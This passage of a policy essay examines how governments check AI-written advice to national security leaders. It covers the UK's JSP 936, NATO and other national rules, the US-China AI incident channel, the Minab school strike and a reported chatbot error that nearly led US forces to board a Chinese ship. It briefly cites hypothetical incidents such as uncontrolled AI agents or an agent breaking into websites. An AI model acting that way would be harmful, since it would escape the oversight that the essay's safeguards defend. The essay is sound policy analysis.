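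Most of these experiments tested people soon after their training, so they don't show whether the effect would last until a crisis a year later. The closest evidence on duration comes from training against biases other than automation bias. In 2015 Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single session with a computer game or a video about biases that matter in intelligence analysis, such as looking for evidence that confirms a belief. The game reduced those biases by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months later, while the video reduced them by about 19% at both points.

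The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgments in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Neither study tested whether training still helps under time pressure.

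Leaders may find it harder to stay vigilant as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A president who has read many sound summaries may not expect the next one to omit an important report.

### The AI for National Security Curriculum

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary to "develop and implement" an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum must train "relevant personnel" to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them informed about the most advanced systems, including their limitations.

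There is no public sign that the two officials have issued the curriculum. It may exist on a classified network or under a title that uses "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires in official documents. The Pentagon has also become less open about its AI work. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, removed details of its priorities and structure from its website. In late November the site listed only two leaders. So the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that nobody has written the curriculum.

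The memorandum does not define "relevant personnel". The phrase could include cabinet members who lead national security agencies, and their deputies, but the text does not name any of them, or the president, as students. It directs the defense secretary only to help create the curriculum. The public text also does not require senior officials to pass a test before they take part in a crisis meeting.

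The rescinded 2024 Framework listed operators, supervisors and readers of AI output as the people to train. It also addressed automation bias, which NSPM-11's public text does not. The new curriculum could still be broader, because it is supposed to cover advanced AI in general, while the Framework tied operator training to particular high-impact systems. Neither document gave an agency the power to require a president to attend training.

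A 2023 international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to covering senior decision-makers. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, governments should train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. A leader who approves an AI-assisted targeting system would fit that description, but one who only reads a model's summary might not.

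On 17 November 2026 the Pentagon said that AI would become a mandatory part of training for its cybersecurity workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). Mark Gorak, the official in charge, also wants job applicants to prove their skills in a timed, realistic test in which they may use AI. The announcement did not mention leaders, though a similar test could suit them.

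### Confidence, judgment and crisis exercises

Training leaders may raise their confidence faster than their judgment. The peak in Horowitz and Kahn's curve is consistent with this, since people with a moderate background deferred to AI most. In a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems and overestimated their own scores by about four points on average. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching people about AI made them overconfident, but it is a reason not to treat a completed course as proof of good judgment.

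Supporters of crisis exercises reply that an exercise tests behaviour directly. In a rehearsal of a Taiwan blockade, organisers could give the deputies a model-written memo whose main prediction conflicts with a report in the annex. Observers would record whether anyone asked for the report before recommending action. Other memos should be sound, so that participants couldn't succeed by rejecting every memo. Organisers would also have to keep the false material away from live systems. In 1979, test data entered a live NORAD system and caused a false warning of a missile attack.

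A single exercise would reveal little about one person. A leader who caught all five planted errors could still, at the 95% confidence level, be someone who misses up to 45% of such errors. Exercises would be better at revealing weaknesses that a whole group shares, such as a consistent failure by deputies to ask what the model left out.

It is difficult to get leaders to take part themselves. In a 1982 nuclear exercise called Ivy League, President Reagan watched while a former secretary of state, William Rogers, played the president. Using a stand-in keeps a president's likely choices secret, but the president misses the practice. Senior officials have sometimes played their own roles, as Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did in the secret Proud Prophet wargame of 1983. A president who did not want to reveal possible decisions could practise questioning a flawed memo in private with a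 few aides.

People who expect a trick in an exercise may look harder for mistakes than they usually would. Organisers could reduce this by planting errors in exercises that are officially about something else, such as evacuation or alliance planning. They could repeat these tests several times a year and after any major change of model, since a leader who is used to one model may misjudge the next.

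## Commitments outside the United States and between governments

A US president who has practised questioning model-written memos may still receive a crisis assessment written in London with a model's help, and China's leader may be relying on models too. Britain's published rules cover such written advice, but they recommend some of the most useful checks rather than requiring them. Agreements between governments are much vaguer, and no government can enforce them.

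### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It is ministry policy, not a statute, and applies to all the ministry's staff. In it, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one.

JSP 936 covers decision-support tools, including those that develop courses of action. A program that proposed ways for a British frigate to join a convoy to Taiwan would clearly fall under it. The directive exempts common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the resulting material carries little risk, though users are still responsible for checking the output. An officer who used Copilot for both routine minutes and a paper on sending the frigate would therefore have to notice that the directive applied to the paper.

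British Ministry of Defence staff must state clearly when they have used AI to produce a document. This duty has no threshold, whereas the American intelligence directive requires a notice only when AI produced or substantially influenced the material. The ministry labelled JSP 936 this way, noting that people and AI had worked together on the cover page and foreword and that people alone had written the rest. Readers can learn from the label which pages involved AI, but not what the AI did.

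| Step | Force | Effect on a memo predicting that Chinese ships will turn back |
|---|---|---|
| State that AI helped to produce the document | Must | The minister knows to ask about the model |
| For high-risk products, give the person who owns the decision's risk access to details of the AI | Should | The minister can find out how staff used and tested it |
| Identify other sources for what the AI advises, and where they came from | Should | Staff look for an embassy cable or intercept that supports the prediction |
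| Have a subject expert check output that supports an important or risky decision | Should | A China specialist reviews the prediction |

The expert check is similar to review by a second reader, which the US Marine Corps message on GenAI.mil does not require. But the check is only recommended, so a command could skip it when time was short. JSP 936 also says it is essential to train users in situations where they must fall back on other ways of working, which would help if the model failed in a crisis.

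### Risk levels and approval

Every use of AI under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive must have a risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Minor and moderate risks stay with the command or agency that runs the project. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force and to "novel and contentious" uses. If the ethical risks are unacceptable, staff must safely halt the system's development or deployment.

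The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. For a model adviser, the main control is usually a person who checks the output. Assessors who assume this person will catch mistakes could give the tool a low rating and approve it locally, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people often miss such mistakes. Approval applies to a type of use rather than to each memo. Staff must repeat the assessment when a change in the system's purpose or output alters the risk, so a move from routine drafting to crisis planning could trigger a new review. Staff might struggle to find time for that review during a blockade.

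It is unclear how consistently British staff follow these rules. The ministry described JSP 936 as an "aiming point" when it published the directive. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen defence organisations, including the armed services and the nuclear weapons maker AWE, had named a senior officer responsible for AI, and over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people. The report summarises what the organisations said about themselves, so it is weak evidence that anyone checked an individual document.

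The UK Ministry of Defence's risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams developing defence AI, so outsiders also cannot tell what rating a planning assistant would receive. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 to help developers work within JSP 936, so the directive evidently remains the basis of British policy. For everyday work, the ministry's *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy* limits staff to generative AI tools that the ministry manages or has approved, and anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action.

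JSP 936 does not bind the rest of the government. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister, is part of the Cabinet Office, so if its staff merged a labelled defence paper into a new summary, JSP 936 would not require them to repeat the label. The 2024 US Framework left a similar gap by not naming the staff of the National Security Council.

### NATO and other national policies

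NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability is the most relevant to written advice because a commander can question a prediction after tracing it to its sources. But the principles do not specify who must approve a model or whether a memo needs a label. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its own principles "closely aligned" with NATO's and supports a NATO review board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

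The principles now apply to working systems, since NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes language models, for its operational command in 2025. Allies may also exchange the results of their own models. JSP 936 requires a responsible officer to make sure that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, but that officer might never see a finished American assessment that arrived without a label saying a model had helped produce it.

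France's defence ministry set out three principles in 2019: respect for international law, sufficient human control and permanent command responsibility. Its ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted some weapons with limited autonomy under human control. Under the 2019 principles, a French officer who forwarded a model's prediction about Beijing would be responsible for it, but the principles include no standard for how thoroughly the officer should check it.

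Israel's military said in 2024 that when AI is used in targeting, intelligence analysts must independently verify that each proposed target meets legal and military requirements. That April, the magazine +972 quoted an anonymous officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target one system recommended. If he was right, some human approvals were little more than a formality. The stated rule covers targets, so it gives little guidance on a model's advice to the cabinet.

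India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Like the assurance rules in NSPM-11, these principles mostly concern the AI system rather than how officials use it. France, Israel and India may each have more specific rules for staff work that are classified or less well known.

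China has stated its policy mainly in diplomatic papers. In a 2021 position paper for a UN conference on weapons, it urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and called for weapons to stay under human control. It also warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, which would include miscalculation by a leader misled by a model. It is unclear how China's military applies this policy to its own planning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

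### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies and public bodies, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The act's preamble also describes international law as a more suitable framework for military AI. However, the law of war mainly governs how countries fight, and it does not require a second person to review a language model's advice on decisions such as whether to impose a blockade.

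Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same language model to banks and to a defence ministry still has duties under the act for the commercial product, such as documenting the model. The ministry might benefit from that documentation, but the act would not regulate how its staff used the model to advise a minister. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, a treaty open to countries outside Europe, also excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security.

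### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

The Political Declaration on military AI, which President Biden's State Department launched in 2023, is more relevant to crisis advice than most of these national policies. Its definition of military AI covers decision support for defence leaders as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, use methods that their own staff can audit, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration also calls for training against automation bias.

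The declaration's nearly 60 endorsers include Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration has no inspectors, court or penalty, so a government could endorse it, do nothing and face only criticism. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still treats the declaration as US policy.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. According to the Spanish Foreign Ministry, that summit ended with a call for governments to make responsible military AI a priority, and the 2024 summit in Seoul set out principles on international law, human control and accountability. The United States endorsed both texts, but China endorsed only the first.

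The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for personnel. Governments would share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each could decide what to withhold.

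By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 60 countries had endorsed the 2024 document, and doubts that there will be another summit. The newest document, REAIM (2026), argues that it is time to put the earlier principles into practice, but only invites governments, companies and researchers to do so.

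| Commitment | United States | China | Relevance to advice for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Includes decision support; asks for oversight, testing and training |
| Hague summit, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | General call for responsible use |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Human control and accountability |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Testing, training and clear chains of command |
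| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Agreed, by the US account | Agreed, by the US account | A human in major operations; no stated limit on advice |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

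Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the announcement did not specify which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would justify using it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, which are different problems from a language model giving a president bad advice.

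In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat wider purpose for the dialogue, which was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The exchange could include how staff check a model's advice, though he did not mention this.

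Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what these would be or when negotiations would begin.

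That day, Bessent also disclosed an understanding about military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said it covered "any military decisions" and then described it as a promise that a person would be involved before any "major military operation". The first description might cover an order to put bombers on alert, but the second might not. Neither version limits the advice a model can give, and neither does the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear launches. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, so later officials will have little to consult if the two governments disagree about what it covers.

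It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a separate session or the channel is operating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

### A warning that a model misled one side

In the earlier example, a false report that China was dispersing its nuclear forces led a president to put bombers on alert. If an analyst found the mistake two hours later, a message to Beijing explaining that the alert was an error and that the aircraft were standing down could stop China from raising its own alert further.

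Nothing announced so far would stop the channel from carrying that message, but its planners seem to have had other incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. A false report that has not yet hurt anyone might fall below that threshold, even though the warning would be most useful then.

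Triolo also said that each government would first need a way to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. Intelligence or military staff would have to report a mistaken assessment, and they would first have to discover the error. Logs would help them trace it. Technical staff could then explain what had happened, but they would need a way to quickly reach people who could change an alert. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that both leaders should be told quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

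Beijing would also have to believe the message. A country preparing an attack might falsely claim that its movements were a computer error, to gain time. The sender could make its message more credible with an action the other side could observe, such as returning bombers to their bases. It would not need to explain how its model worked, so it would reveal fewer secrets. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tensions rose, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

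Warning the other side that *its* model was wrong would be harder. US officials would usually not know what China's systems had told its leaders, and claiming to know could expose American spying. They could still deny a specific event, for example by telling Beijing that a video of US ships firing on a Chinese vessel was fake. That would help even if they did not know whether a person or a model had been fooled.

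A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a model for clearer notification triggers. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could similarly agree to report to each other any false AI-assisted assessment that led to a change in alert or a movement of forces.

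Even with clear triggers, one side might refuse to answer. China declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the two militaries already had a telephone link. An AI channel run by civilian officials might be more likely to stay open during a military dispute, or it might close along with the military channels. Regular test messages would show whether the equipment worked and the staff were at their posts, but not whether either government would reply in a crisis.

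## The argument that restrictions cost decision advantage

Most safeguards take time or staff. The main objection to them is that they reduce the United States' decision advantage, the benefit of understanding a situation and acting on it sooner or better than an adversary. This objection is strongest for weapons that must react in seconds. It is much weaker for a model that advises leaders during a standoff lasting days, when an hour's delay usually does far less harm than acting on a mistake.

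### The case for speed

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains the military's interest in speed with an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has an advantage. Retired general Erik Kurilla, who led US Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, says AI "gives you decision advantage" because it turns hundreds of thousands of data points into something a commander can use. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, says AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk.

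Supporters add that rivals will use the technology whatever Washington decides. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that China was copying American models and removing their guardrails, The Cipher Brief reported. He also said the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, which is too little time for anyone to get a second opinion.

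A rule can delay either the military's adoption of a new model or a decision during a crisis. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" in a passage about adoption, which Small Wars Journal quotes. Michael put the American lead over China at six to 12 months, so a review that held back every new model for half a year could use up much of that lead, but a ten-minute check on a crisis memo would not reduce it.

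### AI in the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the best public example of the speed these officials want. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kurilla says he helped build a system at Central Command that could strike that many or more every day. Lyngaas's sources said AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, went through intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Palantir's Maven Smart System cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Cooper and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both say humans made the decisions to use force.

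These claims describe how many targets the system could handle and how fast, but not how many were correct. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

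The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, Zee News reported, and no civilian protection specialist reviewed the site. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

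Public reporting does not show that AI chose the school. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said she had no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting in Iran but wanted to know for certain, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Maven's role. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing its investigation.

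Critics made their case on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists researchers and human rights advocates among its witnesses, but nobody representing the Pentagon. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The person who presses the button may lack the time, the information or the authority to disagree.

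Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce very different output, and that investigators may struggle to work out why afterward. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI had contributed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, since it can help verify intelligence and spot changes in satellite images. In Minab, software that compared recent images with the old record might have prevented the strike.

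Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence and tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The command evidently thinks some of the time AI saves should go to verification.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Central Command's targeting record provides little evidence that faster strategic advice is better. Staff can often confirm what is at a target, and they make thousands of similar judgments, so they can measure how often they are wrong. A leader's advisers can't check a prediction that Beijing will back down in the same way.

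An incident that CNN disclosed in September is closer to what a language model would do as an adviser. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the Iran war. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

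An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the evidence more closely and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

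The account rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not comment. But it is the clearest public case of a chatbot's mistake bringing the United States close to using force against a nuclear power. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that another source told CNN it was not the only such error since these tools spread through the government. Some senior intelligence officials who broadly support military AI also said that it had pressured analysts to publish faster.

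Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also criticised the decision to revoke NSM-25. However, Trump revoked NSM-25 only on 5 June, so it was still in force when the missiles hit Minab, and probably when the ship report circulated. Its rules did not prevent either failure. They also did not stop US forces from hitting more than 1,000 targets in a day, which makes it harder to argue that they seriously slowed the military down.

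### When a check is worth the time

Suppose staff check a model's advice before anyone acts on it. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *c* the share of errors that the check catches. On average, the check saves *p* × *c* times the loss from wrong action. When the advice is right, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the check only delays a good decision. It is therefore worth making when

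*p* × *c* × (loss from wrong action) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from delay).

If the advice is wrong 5% of the time and the check catches half the errors, the left side is 0.025 times the loss from wrong action and the right side is 0.95 times the loss from delay. The loss from wrong action must therefore be more than 0.95 / 0.025 = 38 times the loss from delay. The percentages here and in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for crisis advice.

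| Situation | Chance the advice is wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong action must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 50% | 38 times the delay |
| Very reliable model | 1% | 50% | 198 times the delay |
| Hurried check | 5% | 10% | 190 times the delay |
| Prediction of intentions in a standoff lasting days | 20% | 50% | 8 times the delay |
| Missile warning in peacetime, with a second sensor | 90% | 90% | 0.12 times the delay |
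| Missile warning during a war, with a second sensor | 10% | 90% | 10 times the delay |

The second row supports the case for speed. As models improve, checking any one memo catches fewer mistakes, and for a routine question about moving supplies the check may no longer be worth the delay. But an action that could start a war could easily do 198 times as much harm as an hour's delay. The third row should concern defenders of human review, since an official who glances at a page and signs it adds delay but catches few mistakes.

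Checking the report about the Chinese ship would clearly have been worth the delay. A cargo ship covers perhaps 15 nautical miles in an hour, so the Navy could have waited for someone to compare the report with the cargo documents and still intercepted the ship. Boarding it because of a chatbot's error might have led to a fight with China.

Checks on missile warnings are valuable in peacetime, when almost every alarm is false, even though short flight times make this look like the hardest case for them. With the figures in the table, waiting for the second sensor is worthwhile unless the delay would do more than about eight times as much harm as a mistaken launch. The case for waiting is weaker once missiles are already flying, because the next warning is more likely to be real. A check that takes longer than the missile's flight cannot help at all.

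The calculation also explains why actions that would do more harm if mistaken should get more checking. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed that an attack was under way. That precaution was easy to reverse, so taking it early made some sense, whereas a launch would have needed much stronger evidence. Even so, a visible precaution can alarm the other side.

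The formula leaves out one drawback of checking, which is that checks can wrongly reject good advice. It also treats delay as unavoidable, although an agency can often reduce it by assigning more people. A ten-minute check on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon has instead been losing some of the people who do this work. Its inspector general reported in May that staff responsible for reducing civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, according to Military Times.

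### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which taking time seems to have helped. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. That day he told his advisers that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles, and they mostly discussed how large an air strike should be. He kept the discovery secret while they argued. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which gave Nikita Khrushchev a chance to back down. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

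The extra days mattered because they let the advisers compare options, but they did not correct the worst gap in American intelligence. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times as many as the CIA thought, and dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know were there. Troops invading after an air strike might have faced nuclear weapons on the beaches. Even a fast model working from the same intelligence would probably have missed those weapons too.

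Delay also had a disadvantage, because a strike on 27 October would have been more dangerous than one a week earlier. Soviet crews had kept working, and the CIA believed by then that all 24 medium-range launchers were operational. Slow communication had no benefit. A conciliatory letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took about half a day to reach Washington in full, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year.

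Supporters of AI could fairly point out that a model might have suggested a blockade in the first hour, much as GPT-4 suggested options that the human committee had missed in the George Mason wargame. Finding options or delivering messages faster might have helped in 1962, but choosing an option faster could have been disastrous, since the president's first choice was an attack. But one crisis that ended well cannot prove a general rule. If a Soviet officer had fired an operational missile, historians might now blame the six days of debate.

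### The adversary's clock and the value of reliability

A faster US decision can also leave the adversary with less time. If Chinese commanders believe that American forces can strike within minutes of an assessment, they may disperse their missiles earlier, give local officers more authority or rely more on their own models. Washington would then have less time to respond, so both governments could end up with less time to think despite having faster systems.

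Mistakes involving AI may also be harder to forgive. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If Chinese officials react the same way, an American error involving AI could provoke a stronger response than one made by humans alone.

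Officials who favour speed would answer that China may automate its decisions whatever Washington does, in which case American restraint would give up an advantage without gaining anything. This argument is strong when applied to interceptors and drone defences, where the slower side may lose. It is weaker for a blockade of Taiwan, because prepared orders can let American ships respond quickly to an attack while the president still takes a day to decide whether to send a convoy. Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge that slow decisions could leave the United States reacting to its adversary, but they also think extra time could help leaders question their assumptions.

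Decision advantage also includes acting better than an adversary, so it depends partly on reliability. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders quickly, and aircraft set out on an operation that officials then had to cancel. One of CNN's sources, quoted in BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A few such reports could also make readers doubt accurate ones, which would slow later decisions.

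Testing can save time in a crisis for the same reason. Leaders will ask how far they can trust a model, as the experts in the Carnegie workshop did. Staff can answer quickly if their agency has already measured how often the model is wrong on similar questions.

### Bans and unapproved tools

A formal ban may lead staff to use tools their agency cannot monitor, such as a chatbot on a personal phone, and so make the rules on logs and labels ineffective as well.

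Military users have complained about bans before. When the Space Force paused the use of web-based generative AI in September 2023, Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, warned that the pause would put the United States years behind China. His company sold one of the affected tools, so he had a commercial interest. There seems to be no public count of how many Space Force staff switched to unapproved tools.

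Evidence from other workplaces suggests that staff might evade restrictions. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. About half of AI users were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, where readers most need to know that it was used. However, Microsoft sells AI to employers and benefits from this finding, and most office workers do not handle secrets. Secure rooms where staff must leave their phones outside make evasion harder, though people can still remember a question and ask it later.

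Providing approved tools does not always stop officials from using unapproved ones. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials discussed strikes on Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, although the government had secure systems for such conversations. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Hegseth had broken department rules. A ban may be hardest to enforce on leaders, because their staff are unlikely to stop them.

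This is a good argument against banning AI from all crisis work, but a weak one against narrow limits. If staff can use an approved model for research, translation and early drafts, they have less reason to evade a rule that people must write the final paper on nuclear options. Staff are also more likely to evade a check that requires a forty-minute form than one that uses an automatic log.

### Safeguards that take almost no time

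Agencies can do much of the work that safeguards require before a crisis, or let software do it while staff write. The times below are rough estimates for one urgent memo.

| Safeguard | When staff or software do the work | Likely delay in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, fixed model versions and training | Beforehand | None |
| Automatic log of prompts, sources and settings | While staff use the model | Almost none |
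| Software label with links to the original reports | While the model writes | Almost none, until a reader follows a link |
| Same question put to several models, several times | While staff read the first answer | A few minutes |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Beforehand, in the system's design | None for advice |
| One-page judgment by people without AI | While others draft the options | None if both start together, otherwise hours |
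| Second reader for claims that could lead to force | After the draft | Ten minutes to an hour |

The Chinese ship report might have needed only a label and a link. Officers would have known what to check before the aircraft took off if the report had included the line "A chatbot identified this cargo, and nobody has checked the result." It is unclear whether the intelligence agencies' labelling directive, ICD 505, covered this analyst or whether the report carried a notice. But according to Ynetnews, officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they examined the report shortly before the operation.

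Checks that do take time can often run alongside preparations. Commanders could have moved the boarding team towards the ship while an analyst reread the intercepts, with the final order depending on the result. Officials did something like this in the end, but only because someone decided to look again. Under a standing rule, a named person would have to do the check, and the boarding order would wait until that person had answered.
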